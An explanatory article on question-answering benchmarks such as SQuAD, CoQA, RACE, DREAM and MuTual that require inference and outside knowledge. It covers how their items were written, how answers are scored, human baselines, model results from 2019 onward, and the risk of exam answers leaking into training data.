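# Question-answering benchmarks that need inference and outside knowledge: how they are built and why models have scored poorly

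## What these benchmarks ask and how answers are scored

A reading comprehension benchmark is a fixed set of texts, questions and reference answers that researchers use to compare how well systems and people understand what they read. A system receives a text and a question about it and returns an answer. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, add that most native speakers should agree that the answer is correct for that text. In question answering more generally, a system may instead take its answer from a database or from anywhere on the web.

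Some of these benchmarks contain questions whose answers the text supports but does not state. Working out such an answer is called inference. The reader has to combine remarks made at different points, often in a conversation, and add a fact that the speakers left out. Models have scored poorly on many of these questions, though many of the low scores come from systems that have since been replaced. Scores also depend on how the questions were created and how the answers were marked.

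### Answers that stand in the text

Programs that answer questions about stories date back to 1977, but the field stayed small for decades because it lacked good data, and large benchmarks appeared only from 2015 on. The best known of the early ones is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). Paid online workers read a paragraph from Wikipedia, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted each answer in the text. They produced 107,785 questions on 536 articles. Every answer is a stretch of text that a system can copy from the paragraph. For example, the answer to a question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity", which appears in the paragraph in the phrase "falls under gravity".

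Questions made this way tend to resemble the sentence that answers them, even though Rajpurkar and colleagues told the workers to use their own words and disabled copy and paste. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues counted the words each question shared with each sentence of its paragraph. For 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The paragraphs have about five sentences, so a random pick would be right about one time in five. The question word narrows the choice further. For example, one question asks when hackers got into the e-mail system of Sony Pictures, and the passage contains only one date. The system Sugawara and colleagues tested found that date from the word "when" alone.

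They also removed every question that either shortcut could help with, meaning those with the answer in the best-matching sentence and those on which the system scored above zero from the first two words. This left 15.7% of the questions. On these, the system's token F1, a score for word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 77.2 to 45.2 out of 100. Some of that fall comes from the selection itself, which removed questions this system found easy.

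A baseline that did little more than match words scored 19.7 F1 in the original experiments, because a system that finds the right sentence must still choose which words in it to copy. The best model from Rajpurkar and colleagues, a simple statistical classifier, chose the right sentence 79.3% of the time and scored 51.0 F1, compared with 86.8 for people. Neural networks passed the human score within four years, but Zeng and colleagues still saw a "giant gap" between such systems and human comprehension.

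### A conversation about a text, and a conversation as the text

The phrase "conversational question answering" covers two tasks. Usually it means that the questions form a conversation about a document. In *CoQA*, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired workers who both saw the same short passage, and one asked about fifteen questions for the other to answer. In one passage, a woman called Jessica is turning 80 and expects her family. The questioner asks "Did she plan to have any visitors?", then "How many?", then "Who?", which can't be understood without the earlier questions. To measure how much people rely on the earlier questions and answers, Reddy and colleagues hid them for 300 questions of one or two words. Human F1 was 19.9 without this history, 79.8 with only the previous question and answer, and 86.4 with the full history.

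*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) hid the document from the person asking the questions. A "student" saw only the heading of a Wikipedia section and the article's opening paragraph, and questioned a "teacher" who had the whole section and replied with excerpts. Since students could not see the text, they could not borrow its wording, and simple text matching did badly. The best models scored 65.4 F1 on CoQA and 60.1 on QuAC, while people scored 88.8 and 81.1. Those models were small networks from 2018, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. *A Survey of the State-of-the-Art in Conversational Question Answering Systems* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense, and much of the work it describes concerns which earlier questions a system should take into account.

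In the other task, the conversation is the text to be understood, and the questions come from outside it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *DREAM*, built the first multiple-choice benchmark of this type from dialogues in English exams. *Advances in Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension* (2021) also lists DREAM separately from tasks in which a system discusses a document with a user. Such a text is made up of turns, each an uninterrupted stretch of speech or writing by one participant. A reader has to keep track of who said what and fill in what was left unsaid. Sun and colleagues point out that people in conversation rarely state obvious facts, such as that Christmas Day falls on 25 December.

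The difference is a matter of degree. Reddy and colleagues examined 150 CoQA questions and found that 27.2% had no verbal cue in the passage. One question was whether a character was loud and boisterous, and the only evidence is that he put his feet down "with the lithe softness of a cat".

### An invented item

In an invented example, Anna and Ben are planning dinner. Anna mentions that she is allergic to shellfish, and Ben later says that the choice tonight is paella or mushroom risotto. The question is which dish Anna should avoid, and the answer is the paella.

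A reader needs both turns to answer the question. Without Anna's, the reader has no reason to rule out either dish. If Ben's is missing, the reader knows about the allergy but not which dishes are on offer. Both turns are part of the evidence, which is the set of sentences or turns that a correct answer rests on. A question that requires two or more separate pieces of evidence is a multi-hop question. The reader also needs to know that paella commonly contains prawns and mussels, which neither speaker says. This is the linking fact, the piece of outside knowledge that connects the evidence to the question. A reader who had never heard of paella would see one remark about shellfish and another about two rice dishes, with no shared word to connect them.

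A reader who knows nothing about paella could still choose it by elimination, because the question implies that one dish is unsafe, and mushrooms are not shellfish. Asking "Which dish, if either, should Anna avoid?" would make that guess much less reliable. Printing "paella" and "risotto" as answer options would also weaken the item, because Ben's turn would become unnecessary and a question that looked multi-hop would need only one turn and one fact.

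Outside knowledge is anything the answer requires that the text does not contain, and it comes in several kinds. Commonsense knowledge is what nearly every adult learns from daily life, such as that people should not eat what they are allergic to. World knowledge covers facts about particular things that a person can look up, such as what goes into a paella. The question about Anna relies on both. Domain knowledge belongs to a profession. If Ben had offered Anna glucosamine tablets for a sore knee, answering would have required knowing that manufacturers often make glucosamine from the shells of crabs and prawns, which a pharmacist is more likely to know than Ben.

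Published labels do not follow these distinctions consistently. Sun and colleagues, who sort the questions in DREAM into matching, summary, logic, arithmetic and commonsense, count the date of Christmas as commonsense. Sugawara and colleagues use a single label, "knowledge", for both commonsense and world knowledge. In RACE, a large set of exam questions, the "world knowledge" label goes mostly to simple arithmetic, such as working out how long a park stays open if it opens at eight and closes at five. The percentages of "commonsense questions" in different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

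### Accuracy and the guessing rate

Multiple-choice questions are scored by accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. The wrong options, called distractors, are meant to look plausible. Accuracy should be compared with the rate expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options and about 33% with three. An accuracy of 44% is well above that rate on four-option questions but below it on two-option questions, where guessing would score 50%.

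One way to put such results on a common scale is the chance-corrected gap. It divides the distance from the model's score to the human score by the distance from guessing to the human score:

$$\text{chance-corrected gap} = \frac{H - M}{H - G}$$

The gap is (H − M) / (H − G), where H is the human score, M the model's score and G the guessing rate. It is 1 for a model that scores the same as guessing, 0 for one that matches people and negative for one that beats them. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains nearly 98,000 four-option questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Random guessing scored 24.9%, the best model tested in the paper 44.1% and paid online workers 73.3%. The gap is therefore (73.3 − 44.1) / (73.3 − 24.9), or about 0.60, which means the model's score was about two fifths of the way from the guessing rate to the workers' score.

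The guessing rate can be too low a baseline. Sugawara and colleagues ran a neural reader on RACE with the passage and the options but only the first word of each question. It scored 36.4%, against 42.7% with the full question, so it kept nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing. They suspect that the wrong options appear in the passage less often than the right one.

### Token F1 and the LLM judge

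Free-text answers are harder to mark, because a correct answer can take many forms. The strictest method is exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to a reference. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as two bags of words, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

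$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference is "26 December" and a model answers "The man's birthday is 26 December." Scoring ignores the article and the full stop, which leaves five words. Two of them are in the reference, so precision is 2/5. Both words of the reference are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is therefore 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57, even though the answer is entirely right. The wrong answer "25 December" has one of its two words in common with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If a question has several reference answers, scorers usually compare the model's answer with each and keep the highest score. Papers often multiply F1 by 100, as with the SQuAD and CoQA figures.

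An average F1 score can also hide uneven performance. Choi and colleagues therefore counted how often their model did at least as well as the average person on QuAC. It did so on 55% of the questions, but on every question in only 4% of the dialogues.

Many newer benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers as right or wrong. The judge is typically given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) used LLM judges on benchmarks whose answers are copied from a text, and found that they agreed with human marking more closely than F1 did, though judges also make errors.

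### What a human baseline measures

The human baseline in all these comparisons is the score that people reach on the same items. It depends on who the people are and how researchers tested them, and researchers have used "human performance" for two quite different numbers.

RACE reports both an average human score and a ceiling. The average, 73.3%, comes from online workers, who scored 85.1% on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school ones. Lai and colleagues doubted that every worker had read the long passages carefully, so they also checked by hand what share of the questions were unambiguous and had a correct answer. They called that share, 94.5%, the "ceiling human performance". It is roughly the best score a flawless reader could expect, not one that any group of readers achieved. Using it instead of the workers' average widens the chance-corrected gap from 0.60 to 0.72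 for the same model answers. The ceiling may also overstate the quality of the questions. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) re-examined RACE in *EMBRACE* and judged that a considerable number of its questions failed basic requirements for a reading test.

Even a true average can vary with the method. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues had at least three workers' answers to each test question, and they treated one as the human's attempt and the others as references. This gave 86.8 F1 on the test questions and 90.5 on the development questions, a separate set used while building a system. *NewsQA* (2016) reports 80.7 for people on SQuAD using a different procedure, while *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) gives 91.2. A system scoring 85 would be above only one of these four human scores. People lost many of their points because of how answers were marked. One person would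 highlight "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough", though both had understood the passage. People also had one fewer reference to match than the models did, which lowered their score. CoQA and QuAC corrected this by giving models and people the same number of references.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, in which a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education works on the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Having online workers answer exam questions at their own pace falls some way short of this standard. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines need more rigour and fuller reporting before people can be compared with models. The workshop version of their work, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent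 Human Baselines* (2025), found shortcomings of method across 113 human baselines. Reports often omit even the basic conditions. Of the 101 benchmarks combining images and text that *HumanVQA* (2026) covers, 49 have a human baseline, but only one report states how much time people had.

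## Dialogues from English exams (DREAM)

Sun and colleagues collected DREAM's dialogues and questions from exams that test how well Chinese learners aged 12 to 22 understand English. These include the National College Entrance Examination, the College English Test and the Public English Test, as well as practice papers. Some of the exams test listening and others reading, but DREAM presents every dialogue as text. English teachers and other education specialists wrote the questions to find out what a learner had understood, whereas online workers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at a paragraph.

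DREAM has 10,197 questions on 6,444 dialogues, and each question has three answer options. Where an exam offered more than three, Sun and colleagues dropped wrong ones at random. They also removed duplicates and randomly split the material into 60% for training, 20% for development and 20% for testing, keeping all questions about a dialogue in the same part. The test part has 2,041 questions.

Most of the dialogues are short and simple. On average, a dialogue has two speakers, 4.7 turns and about 86 words, though the longest has 48 turns. The proofreading program Grammarly found 11 spelling errors in a sample of DREAM and 146 in the same amount of dialogue from the television series *Friends*, so exam dialogues are tidier than much everyday conversation. It also rated DREAM's language as easy enough for an average ten-year-old, so the vocabulary seldom makes a question hard. A system can't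 answer most questions by copying from the dialogue, because only 16.3% of the correct answers appear in it word for word.

### The birthday question

In one dialogue, a woman mentions that tomorrow is Christmas Day, and a man replies that his birthday is in two days. The task is to choose the date of his birthday from 25, 26 and 27 December.

Neither speaker mentions a date. From the woman's turn, the reader learns that today is the day before Christmas. The reader then has to supply the linking fact, that Christmas Day is 25 December, which makes today 24 December. The man's birthday is two days after that:

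$$25 - 1 + 2 = 26$$

The 25 is the date of Christmas, which the reader must know from outside the dialogue. The 1 comes from the woman's turn and the 2 from the man's. The wrong options match likely mistakes. A reader who adds two days to Christmas instead of to today gets 27 December, and one who notices only the holiday gets 25 December.

Another question about the same dialogue asks how the man will travel to his wife's parents. He says they had planned to take the train, but his wife wants to go to the airport because so many people are travelling. The answer is "By plane", although nobody mentions a plane, and the wrong option "By train" repeats a word he used.

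The woman has no reason to tell the man when Christmas is, because he already knows. Sun and colleagues say that speakers leave out such details for efficiency. Speakers can also leave out whatever they can both see or hear. In another dialogue, a woman tells a man to hurry because a plane arrives at 10:50 and it is already 10:40. He tells her to relax, saying that her watch must be fast and they still have twenty minutes. The speakers follow this easily, but the dialogue never states the correct time, so a reader with only the transcript has to reject 10:40 and subtract twenty minutes from 10:50 to get 10:30.

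### Types of question

Two annotators labelled a random quarter of the development and test questions, about 1,020 in all, to find out what the questions demand. They put 11.7% under "matching", meaning that a single sentence of the dialogue states or paraphrases the answer. For example, if a man says he is interested in renting a two-bedroom apartment, a matching question might ask what kind of room he wants to rent.

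The other 88.3% are "reasoning" questions, with four narrower labels:

- **Summary** (12.1%): the reader needs the whole dialogue, for example to say what the speakers are talking about or how they know each other.
- **Logic** (72.5%): the reader has to combine several sentences, but the question is not a summary question.
- **Arithmetic** (4.4%): the reader has to calculate something.
- **Commonsense** (33.7%): the reader needs a fact that the dialogue does not contain.

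A question can have more than one of these labels. The birthday question counts as logic, arithmetic and commonsense.

The "logic" category includes every question that needs several sentences and is not a summary question, whether or not it requires a difficult deduction. Summary and logic questions together make up the 84.6% that require more than one sentence. The share that requires joining different turns may be lower, because a single turn can contain several sentences.

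"Commonsense" is just as varied. It covers the date of Christmas and the knowledge that someone who says cola tastes like medicine probably dislikes it. It can also involve working out a person's motive, which is a different task from recalling a date. In one dialogue, a boy called Tom refuses to clean his shoes because they will only get dirty again tomorrow. When he asks for food, his mother answers that he would only be hungry again tomorrow. The question is why she says she won't feed him, and the correct answer is that she wants to correct his bad habit.

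Sun and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the annotators agreed on the labels. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.67 on the development questions and 0.68 on the test questions. That is substantial agreement, but the annotators still disagreed often enough to make the percentages approximate. For instance, summary questions make up 8.4% of the development sample and 15.9% of the test sample, a bigger difference than chance would usually produce between two random samples of about 510 questions.

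### The first scores, from 2019

Random guessing scored 33.4% on the test questions. Choosing the option that shared the most words with the dialogue scored 42.0%. A rule-based method from 2013 scored 44.6%. It slides a window along the dialogue to find the stretch that best matches the words of the question and an option, then lowers that option's score if its words are far from the question's.

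Sun and colleagues also tested three neural networks designed for written passages, which scored 39.8%, 41.3% and 45.5%. The best beat the rule-based method by less than one percentage point. Sun and colleagues concluded that these networks relied mainly on the surface wording of the text, which was not enough to answer DREAM's questions.

They then built three systems that used outside knowledge and kept track of who was speaking. The first extended the sliding-window method with ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts and word associations, and gave extra weight to the turns of the person the question was about. It scored 50.1%. The second, a decision-tree classifier, combined similar information with counts of how often words appear near each other in Reddit posts, and scored 52.8%.

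The third was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. OpenAI had pre-trained it to predict the next word in thousands of books, and Sun and colleagues trained it further on DREAM. They also added a signal that marked which words were spoken by the person the question was about. This model scored 57.4%. The best result, 59.5%, came from a majority vote among three copies of the transformer and one decision-tree classifier.

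The human score of 95.5% is the average of two annotators on a sample of test questions, not the score of learners sitting the exams. The annotators judged 98.6% of the sampled questions valid, meaning unambiguous and with exactly one correct option. As with RACE, the share of valid questions sets a ceiling on accuracy.

With the human average as the target, the chance-corrected gap for the best system was

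$$\frac{95.5 - 59.5}{95.5 - 33.4} = \frac{36.0}{62.1} \approx 0.58$$

The gap was 0.81 for the best of the three older neural networks. The first models tested on RACE had much lower accuracy than the DREAM ensemble but left almost the same gap. The gaps were similar because RACE has more options per question and a lower human average.

### What the ablations show about outside knowledge

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it does. Sun and colleagues ran their ablation on the development questions, where guessing scored 32.8%.

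Information about the speakers helped a little. Without it, the rule-based method and the decision-tree classifier each lost 1.4 points, and the transformer lost 1.7. Outside knowledge helped the first two systems more than speaker information did. The rule-based method fell from 51.4% to 46.7% without ConceptNet, and the classifier fell from 53.3% to 47.1% without ConceptNet and the word counts from Reddit.

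One question that the classifier then got wrong concerns a man who suggests eating onions often. When a woman reminds him that he hates them, he answers that, according to the newspaper, onions protect people from flu and colds, and that health matters more than taste. The question is what we learn about the man, and the correct option is "He is health-conscious," although no sentence in the dialogue describes him that way.

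Removing the transformer's pre-training lowered accuracy by far the most. When Sun and colleagues started the same network from random values and trained it only on DREAM, its accuracy dropped from 57.6% to 36.2%, which is 3.4 points above guessing. They describe what a pre-trained model has learned as a tacit form of general world knowledge. If so, the 21.4-point drop shows how much such knowledge helps the model answer DREAM's questions.

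But pre-training on thousands of books also teaches a network grammar, the meanings of words and different ways of saying the same thing. Without it, the network had to learn English from 6,116 training questions alone. It scored below the 41.7% that simple word counting, which requires no knowledge of the world, reached on the same development questions. So the network had failed to learn even a crude matching strategy, and at least part of the drop was not caused by missing facts. The result shows that this transformer needed pre-training to do well on DREAM, but not how many of the 21.4 points came from facts such as the date of Christmas.

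The ConceptNet ablations are somewhat better evidence because they removed less. But ConceptNet helps a system recognise words with similar meanings as well as connect facts, so some of the loss may again come from vocabulary. A cleaner test would add only the missing fact to the dialogue and see whether the model's answers improved.

### Where the 2019 systems went wrong

**Dialogue length.** The transformer did best on dialogues of up to ten turns. On longer ones, it scored 55.7%, below both the rule-based method (56.8%) and the decision-tree classifier (57.4%). That is only 1.7 points below its overall test score, though Sun and colleagues describe the drop as severe. The rule-based method did 6.7 points better on long dialogues than it did overall, so the transformer's weakness on them explains only part of why the ranking changed. Sun and colleagues suggest first picking out the sentences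 relevant to the question, rather than giving the system the whole dialogue.

**Distractors.** In 54.5% of the development questions, at least one wrong option resembled the wording of the dialogue more closely than the right one did. Among the questions that all three systems got wrong, 73.0% had such an option. Some of these distractors attach a detail to the wrong person. In the birthday dialogue, one question asks how the two speakers are related, and "Husband and wife" is tempting because the man talks about his wife. Others are true but do not answer the question. Tom did have lunch at school, as his mother says, but that is not why she refuses him food.

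**Question type.** The systems also differed in which questions they could answer, as their scores on the labelled development questions show:

| Question type | Decision-tree classifier | Transformer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Matching | 68.1% | 57.0% |
| Logic | 49.7% | 55.0% |
| Summary | 47.1% | 73.6% |
| Commonsense | 41.7% | 53.4% |
| Arithmetic | 24.5% | 30.2% |

The classifier did far better on matching questions than on commonsense ones, as one would expect if missing knowledge were the main obstacle. But the transformer's scores on the two types were only 3.6 points apart, and it got more than 40% of the matching questions wrong, even though a single sentence supports the answer to each. The need for outside knowledge therefore cannot have caused most of the transformer's difficulty.

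Both systems scored below the guessing rate on arithmetic, but there were only about 26 arithmetic questions, so a few different answers would change that result. Sun and colleagues note that most of these problems need just one simple equation. Setting it up is harder because the numbers come from informal conversation and some of them, like the time on the woman's watch, are wrong.

### Later models

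Better pre-trained models soon left these scores behind. The leaderboard for DREAM, where Sun and colleagues list results that other researchers send in, includes the following:

| Date | System | Accuracy | Chance-corrected gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| February 2019 | Ensemble by Sun and colleagues | 59.5% | 0.58 |
| April 2019 | BERT-Large | 66.8% | 0.46 |
| July 2019 | XLNet-Large | 72.0% | 0.38 |
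| October 2019 | RoBERTa-Large with MMM | 88.9% | 0.11 |
| February 2020 | ALBERT-xxlarge with DUMA and multi-task learning | 91.8% | 0.06 |
| June 2022 | ALBERT-xxlarge with HRCA+ and multi-task learning | 92.6% | 0.05 |

BERT, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT are all transformers pre-trained on large amounts of text. DUMA and HRCA+ are extra components that compare the dialogue with the question and its options. MMM is a training method. The model is trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another before it trains on DREAM, and it also learns from other multiple-choice reading tests.

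The biggest jump, from 72.0% to 88.9%, took less than three months. Both the underlying model and the training method changed between those two entries, so the scores don't show which mattered more. Results with ALBERT suggest that a strong underlying model can account for most of the improvement. With DUMA but no training on other tests, ALBERT scored 90.4%, and adding that training raised the score by only 1.4 points. In 2021, *Advances in Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension* still described DREAM as "quite challenging", a year after the leaderboard had passed 91%.

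By June 2022, the gap between the best system and the human average had narrowed to just 2.9 points, or about 59 of the 2,041 test questions. The human average is based on two people's answers to a quarter of those questions. The best system was still six points below the ceiling of 98.6%.

A high overall score can also hide weakness on a rare type of question. Arithmetic questions make up 3.6% of the labelled test sample, so a model could get them all wrong and still score about 96%.

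The leaderboard has no entry after June 2022, so it includes no language models from 2025 or 2026. Some researchers have since tested newer models on altered forms of DREAM, but those scores do not belong in the table. *Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations* (2023) withheld the answer options because people who ask about a conversation in real life do not supply a list of possible answers. The model wrote its own answer, and a program then chose the option most similar to it. This prevents the model from getting help by comparing options, but it makes the score depend on how the program measures similarity. The program could choose the wrong option for the birthday question, where the options differ by a single number.

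In *AudioBench*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2024) turned about 1,900 DREAM items into synthetic speech with 60 different voices. Four models that process audio directly scored between 55.9 and 66.7 out of 100. A two-step system, in which the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the audio and Meta's language model Llama 3 answered from the transcript, scored 86.1. These scores are marks from an LLM judge rather than the percentage of correct options chosen. The judge was also a version of Llama 3, so it may have favoured answers from a model of the same family. Systems also lose marks for mishearing the speech, even if they would have understood the written dialogue.

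A current language model would very probably do at least as well on the original questions as the best systems of 2022. Those questions might also have been in its training data.

### Exam questions in training data

Sun and colleagues took all of the exam problems from freely accessible websites, which they list in the released dataset. They also keep the full dataset, with the labels for question types, in a public repository. A developer who gathers training text from the web could easily pick up the dialogues together with their answers. MuTual, another benchmark made from English exams, carries a similar risk.

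Ordinary web pages can train a model to answer questions even if nobody intends it. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) gives the example of sites that list trivia questions with their answers. A model that learns by predicting the next word in such a list is also practicing answering trivia questions. The paper hypothesizes that this kind of practice explains much of how language models handle tasks they were not deliberately trained to do. A page of exam dialogues with an answer key would give a model the same kind of practice.

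Developers may also deliberately include a benchmark when they train a model on many existing datasets to improve how it follows instructions. *SeaEval for Multilingual Foundation Models* (2023), which used 300 DREAM questions to compare language models, warns that training may have exposed one of them, BLOOMZ, to DREAM's answers. If so, comparing it with models without such training could be unfair.

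Exam material in the training data can help a model learn the style of the questions, such as how often they are about the relationship between two speakers. This is less of a problem than memorising the answers to particular test questions, since DREAM supplies 6,116 training questions for learning the style. A model that has memorised "26th, December" can answer the birthday question without using the date of Christmas or doing any arithmetic.

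The transformer that scored 57.4% in 2019 was pre-trained on books, so exposure to exam websites cannot explain its score. It is uncertain how much such exposure has raised the scores of models trained on text from across the web. *SeaEval* shuffles the answer options, which prevents a model from relying on memory of the correct letter, but the model can still rely on memory of the answer's wording.

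Rewriting the questions would be a stronger check. For example, if the woman said that tomorrow was New Year's Day and the options were 1, 2 and 3 January, the man's birthday would fall on 2 January. The reasoning would be the same, but the memorised answer would no longer be among the options.

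## Choosing the reply that fits the conversation (MuTual and CHARPEVAL)

A conversation can test a reader without an explicit question. The reader sees the conversation up to some point and picks the reply that fits from several options. This task, called response selection, comes from work on chatbots that choose their replies from a stored collection instead of writing them.

Older reply-selection benchmarks mostly rewarded finding a reply on the right topic. On the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, which comes from technical-support chat logs, BERT picked the right reply out of ten 85.8% of the time, and simple word matching did so about 55% of the time. Chatbots still gave replies that were illogical or contradicted common sense. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore built *MuTual*, a benchmark in which all four candidate replies are on topic but only one is consistent with the conversation.

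### From exam question to reply

Like DREAM, MuTual comes from English exams for Chinese students, specifically high-school listening tests on public websites. Each exam question came with a recorded conversation and answer options. Where there were more than three options, Cui and colleagues cut them to three. Software transcribed the recordings and annotators corrected the transcripts. The annotators made 8,860 MuTual items from 11,323 exam questions on 6,371 conversations.

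To make an item, an annotator cut the conversation off after the clues to the exam answer had appeared. The annotator then wrote one next turn that agreed with the correct exam option and one for each of the two wrong options. The fourth reply was also based on the correct option but was wrong in some other way.

In one published item, a man tells a woman that she forgot her phone, and asks whether she enjoyed her dinner. She says that everything was perfect, that "your restaurant" suited the whole family, and that she had time to talk with her sisters. There are four candidates for the man's next turn:

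- He thanks her for complimenting the restaurant.
- He apologises that she is not having a good time.
- He says goodbye to his brother.
- He tells "honey" to hurry or they will be late for dinner.

The reader can tell from "your restaurant" that the man works there and the woman is a customer. Waiters do not usually call customers "honey" or "brother", which rules out the two replies that use those words. The apology would suit a waiter, but not one whose customer is delighted, so the reader has to check the woman's attitude as well as how the speakers are related.

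Nobody asks how the speakers are related, but two of the candidate replies address a relative or a partner. This strongly hints that the relationship matters, so part of the exam question remains. A reader who had to write the man's reply would not get that hint.

The five annotators, graduate students of English, practised on 170 items until their work was accurate enough. Two inspectors threw out any item if they doubted that it had exactly one correct reply. Each wrong reply had to make sense by itself and be wrong only in the context of the conversation. Cui and colleagues encouraged annotators to copy phrases from the dialogue into the wrong replies, so that matching words would not help a model find the right one. As a result, 10.63% of the words in wrong replies also occur in the dialogue, compared with 9.98% in right ones.

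### Six types of reasoning

Cui and colleagues sorted a sample of the test items into six types:

| Type | Share | What the reader works out | Example |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Intention | 31% | What a speaker is going to do | A student who has won a scholarship will stay at school |
| Several facts | 24% | How details from different places fit together | A painting bought for $2,000 in 1935 is now worth $2,000,000 |
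| Situation | 16% | Where the speakers are or how they are related | A smoker who hears that no table is free is not in a hospital or on a bus |
| Attitude | 13% | How a speaker feels about something | A singer whose legs shook on stage was nervous |
| Other commonsense | 9% | Some other everyday fact | A restaurant with no empty tables is popular |
| Algebra | 7% | The result of a calculation | If two tickets cost $9, each costs $4.50 |

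In the scholarship item, a woman has heard that a man was struggling to pay his school fees. He replies that he did have difficulties, but he has received the scholarship and things are improving. In the correct reply, she says she is glad he will continue his studies. He never says that he will, so the reader has to supply the fact that scholarships help pay for studying. In the wrong replies, she asks why he is dropping out, whether he means to try for a scholarship, and why he hasn't received one. The word "received" alone rules out the last two. Only the first requires thought, because it fits what she had heard but not what he has just said.

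The painting item needs no outside knowledge. Its wrong replies change the year, the price or the object, and a careful reader can catch each change by checking the dialogue. It is therefore unclear how many MuTual items depend on a fact from outside the text. Only 9% are labelled "other commonsense", but Cui and colleagues say that algebra and situation items also rely heavily on commonsense, and counting those would raise the share to 32%.

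Having a single right reply also makes the test somewhat artificial. Lee, Lee and Gan (2025) point out in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs* that a conversation usually allows many suitable replies. MuTual limits the choice to four replies, but a person might still say some of the wrong ones. When the ticket seller asks for $9, one wrong reply has the customer ask whether the total shouldn't be $4.50, which a customer who had misread the price might ask. Cui and colleagues accept that some wrong replies could be reasonable in extreme cases, and count the most appropriate reply as correct.

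### The first scores, and MuTual-plus

Cui and colleagues also made a harder version, MuTual-plus, by replacing one of the four replies at random with a "safe" reply such as "Could you repeat that?" The safe reply is the correct answer only when it replaces the original right reply, which otherwise remains the best choice. A model therefore has to judge whether any of the other replies is good enough, as well as which is best. Always choosing the safe reply would score about 25%, the same as guessing.

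These are the main results from 2020, as the percentage of test items on which each system ranked the right reply first:

| System | MuTual | MuTual-plus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Word matching | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| GPT-2, trained further on MuTual's training items | 39.2% | 22.6% |
| BERT | 64.8% | 51.4% |
| RoBERTa, scoring each reply separately | 71.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, comparing all four replies | 68.6% | 64.3% |
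| People | 93.8% | 93.0% |

The human scores come from three specialists in language technology. The best model's chance-corrected gap to those scores was 0.33 on MuTual and 0.42 on MuTual-plus. On MuTual, RoBERTa ranked the right reply first or second 89.2% of the time, and in about three fifths of its errors the right reply came second.

Two networks designed to match replies with dialogues scored 24.1% and 29.9% on MuTual, more than 50 points below their results on the Ubuntu corpus. Copying phrases into the wrong replies evidently hurt methods that relied on matching text.

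On MuTual-plus, the version of RoBERTa that compared the replies did much worse when it had not been trained with safe ones. It scored 40.2% after training only on the original MuTual, and 64.3% after training on MuTual-plus. The right reply was in its top two 84.5% of the time in both cases, so without that training it could still narrow the choice to two, but could not reliably rank a request to repeat something against an ordinary reply.

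**Types of reasoning.** BERT and RoBERTa both did poorly on algebra and situation items, and RoBERTa was clearly better than BERT on attitude and on joining several facts. Several of the researchers worked at Microsoft Research Asia, whose summary, *ACL 2020丨MuTual*, lists intention rather than situation among the weak types. In one algebra item, a man says it is 5:00 pm and New York is six hours behind. The right reply is that it is 11:00 am there, but RoBERTa chose the one that asks whether it is 5:00 pm there as well. In another item, a man wants to rent a flat near the university, and RoBERTa chose a reply about enrolment, which relates to the word "university" but not to what he is trying to do.

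RoBERTa scored 73.1% on two-turn dialogues and 71.2% on those with six or more turns. The version that compared replies did better on the long dialogues, scoring 75.0% on them and 68.1% on the short ones. Cui and colleagues conclude that MuTual is hard because of the reasoning it requires, not the length of the dialogue history. The dialogues average only 4.7 turns, though, so these results provide little evidence about hour-long conversations.

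### Taking the dialogue away

Cui and colleagues also tested RoBERTa with turns missing from the dialogue, starting with the earliest. The more turns they removed, the worse it did, and they take this as a sign that every turn matters. But with no dialogue at all, the version that scored replies separately still chose correctly 43.7% of the time, and the version that compared them reached 47.7%. For the latter, the share of its advantage over guessing that remained was

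$$\frac{47.7 - 25.0}{68.6 - 25.0} = \frac{22.7}{43.6} \approx 0.52$$

In other words, this model kept about half of its advantage when there was no conversation to reply to. The other version kept 40%.

If the wrong replies were all as natural as the right one when read alone, as Cui and colleagues intended, neither version should have beaten 25%. The version that scored each reply separately had no access to the alternatives, so some clues must lie within individual replies. Comparing replies may reveal more. Annotators based two of the four on the correct exam option, so the right reply often closely resembles a wrong one. In the restaurant item, for example, two replies treat the woman as a customer and the other two do not. A model could learn to choose one of the similar pair without any information about the dinner.

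These models were trained on full dialogues but tested on the replies alone. A model also trained on the replies alone would probably have learned more of these clues, so 47.7% may understate how much the replies reveal about the correct answer.

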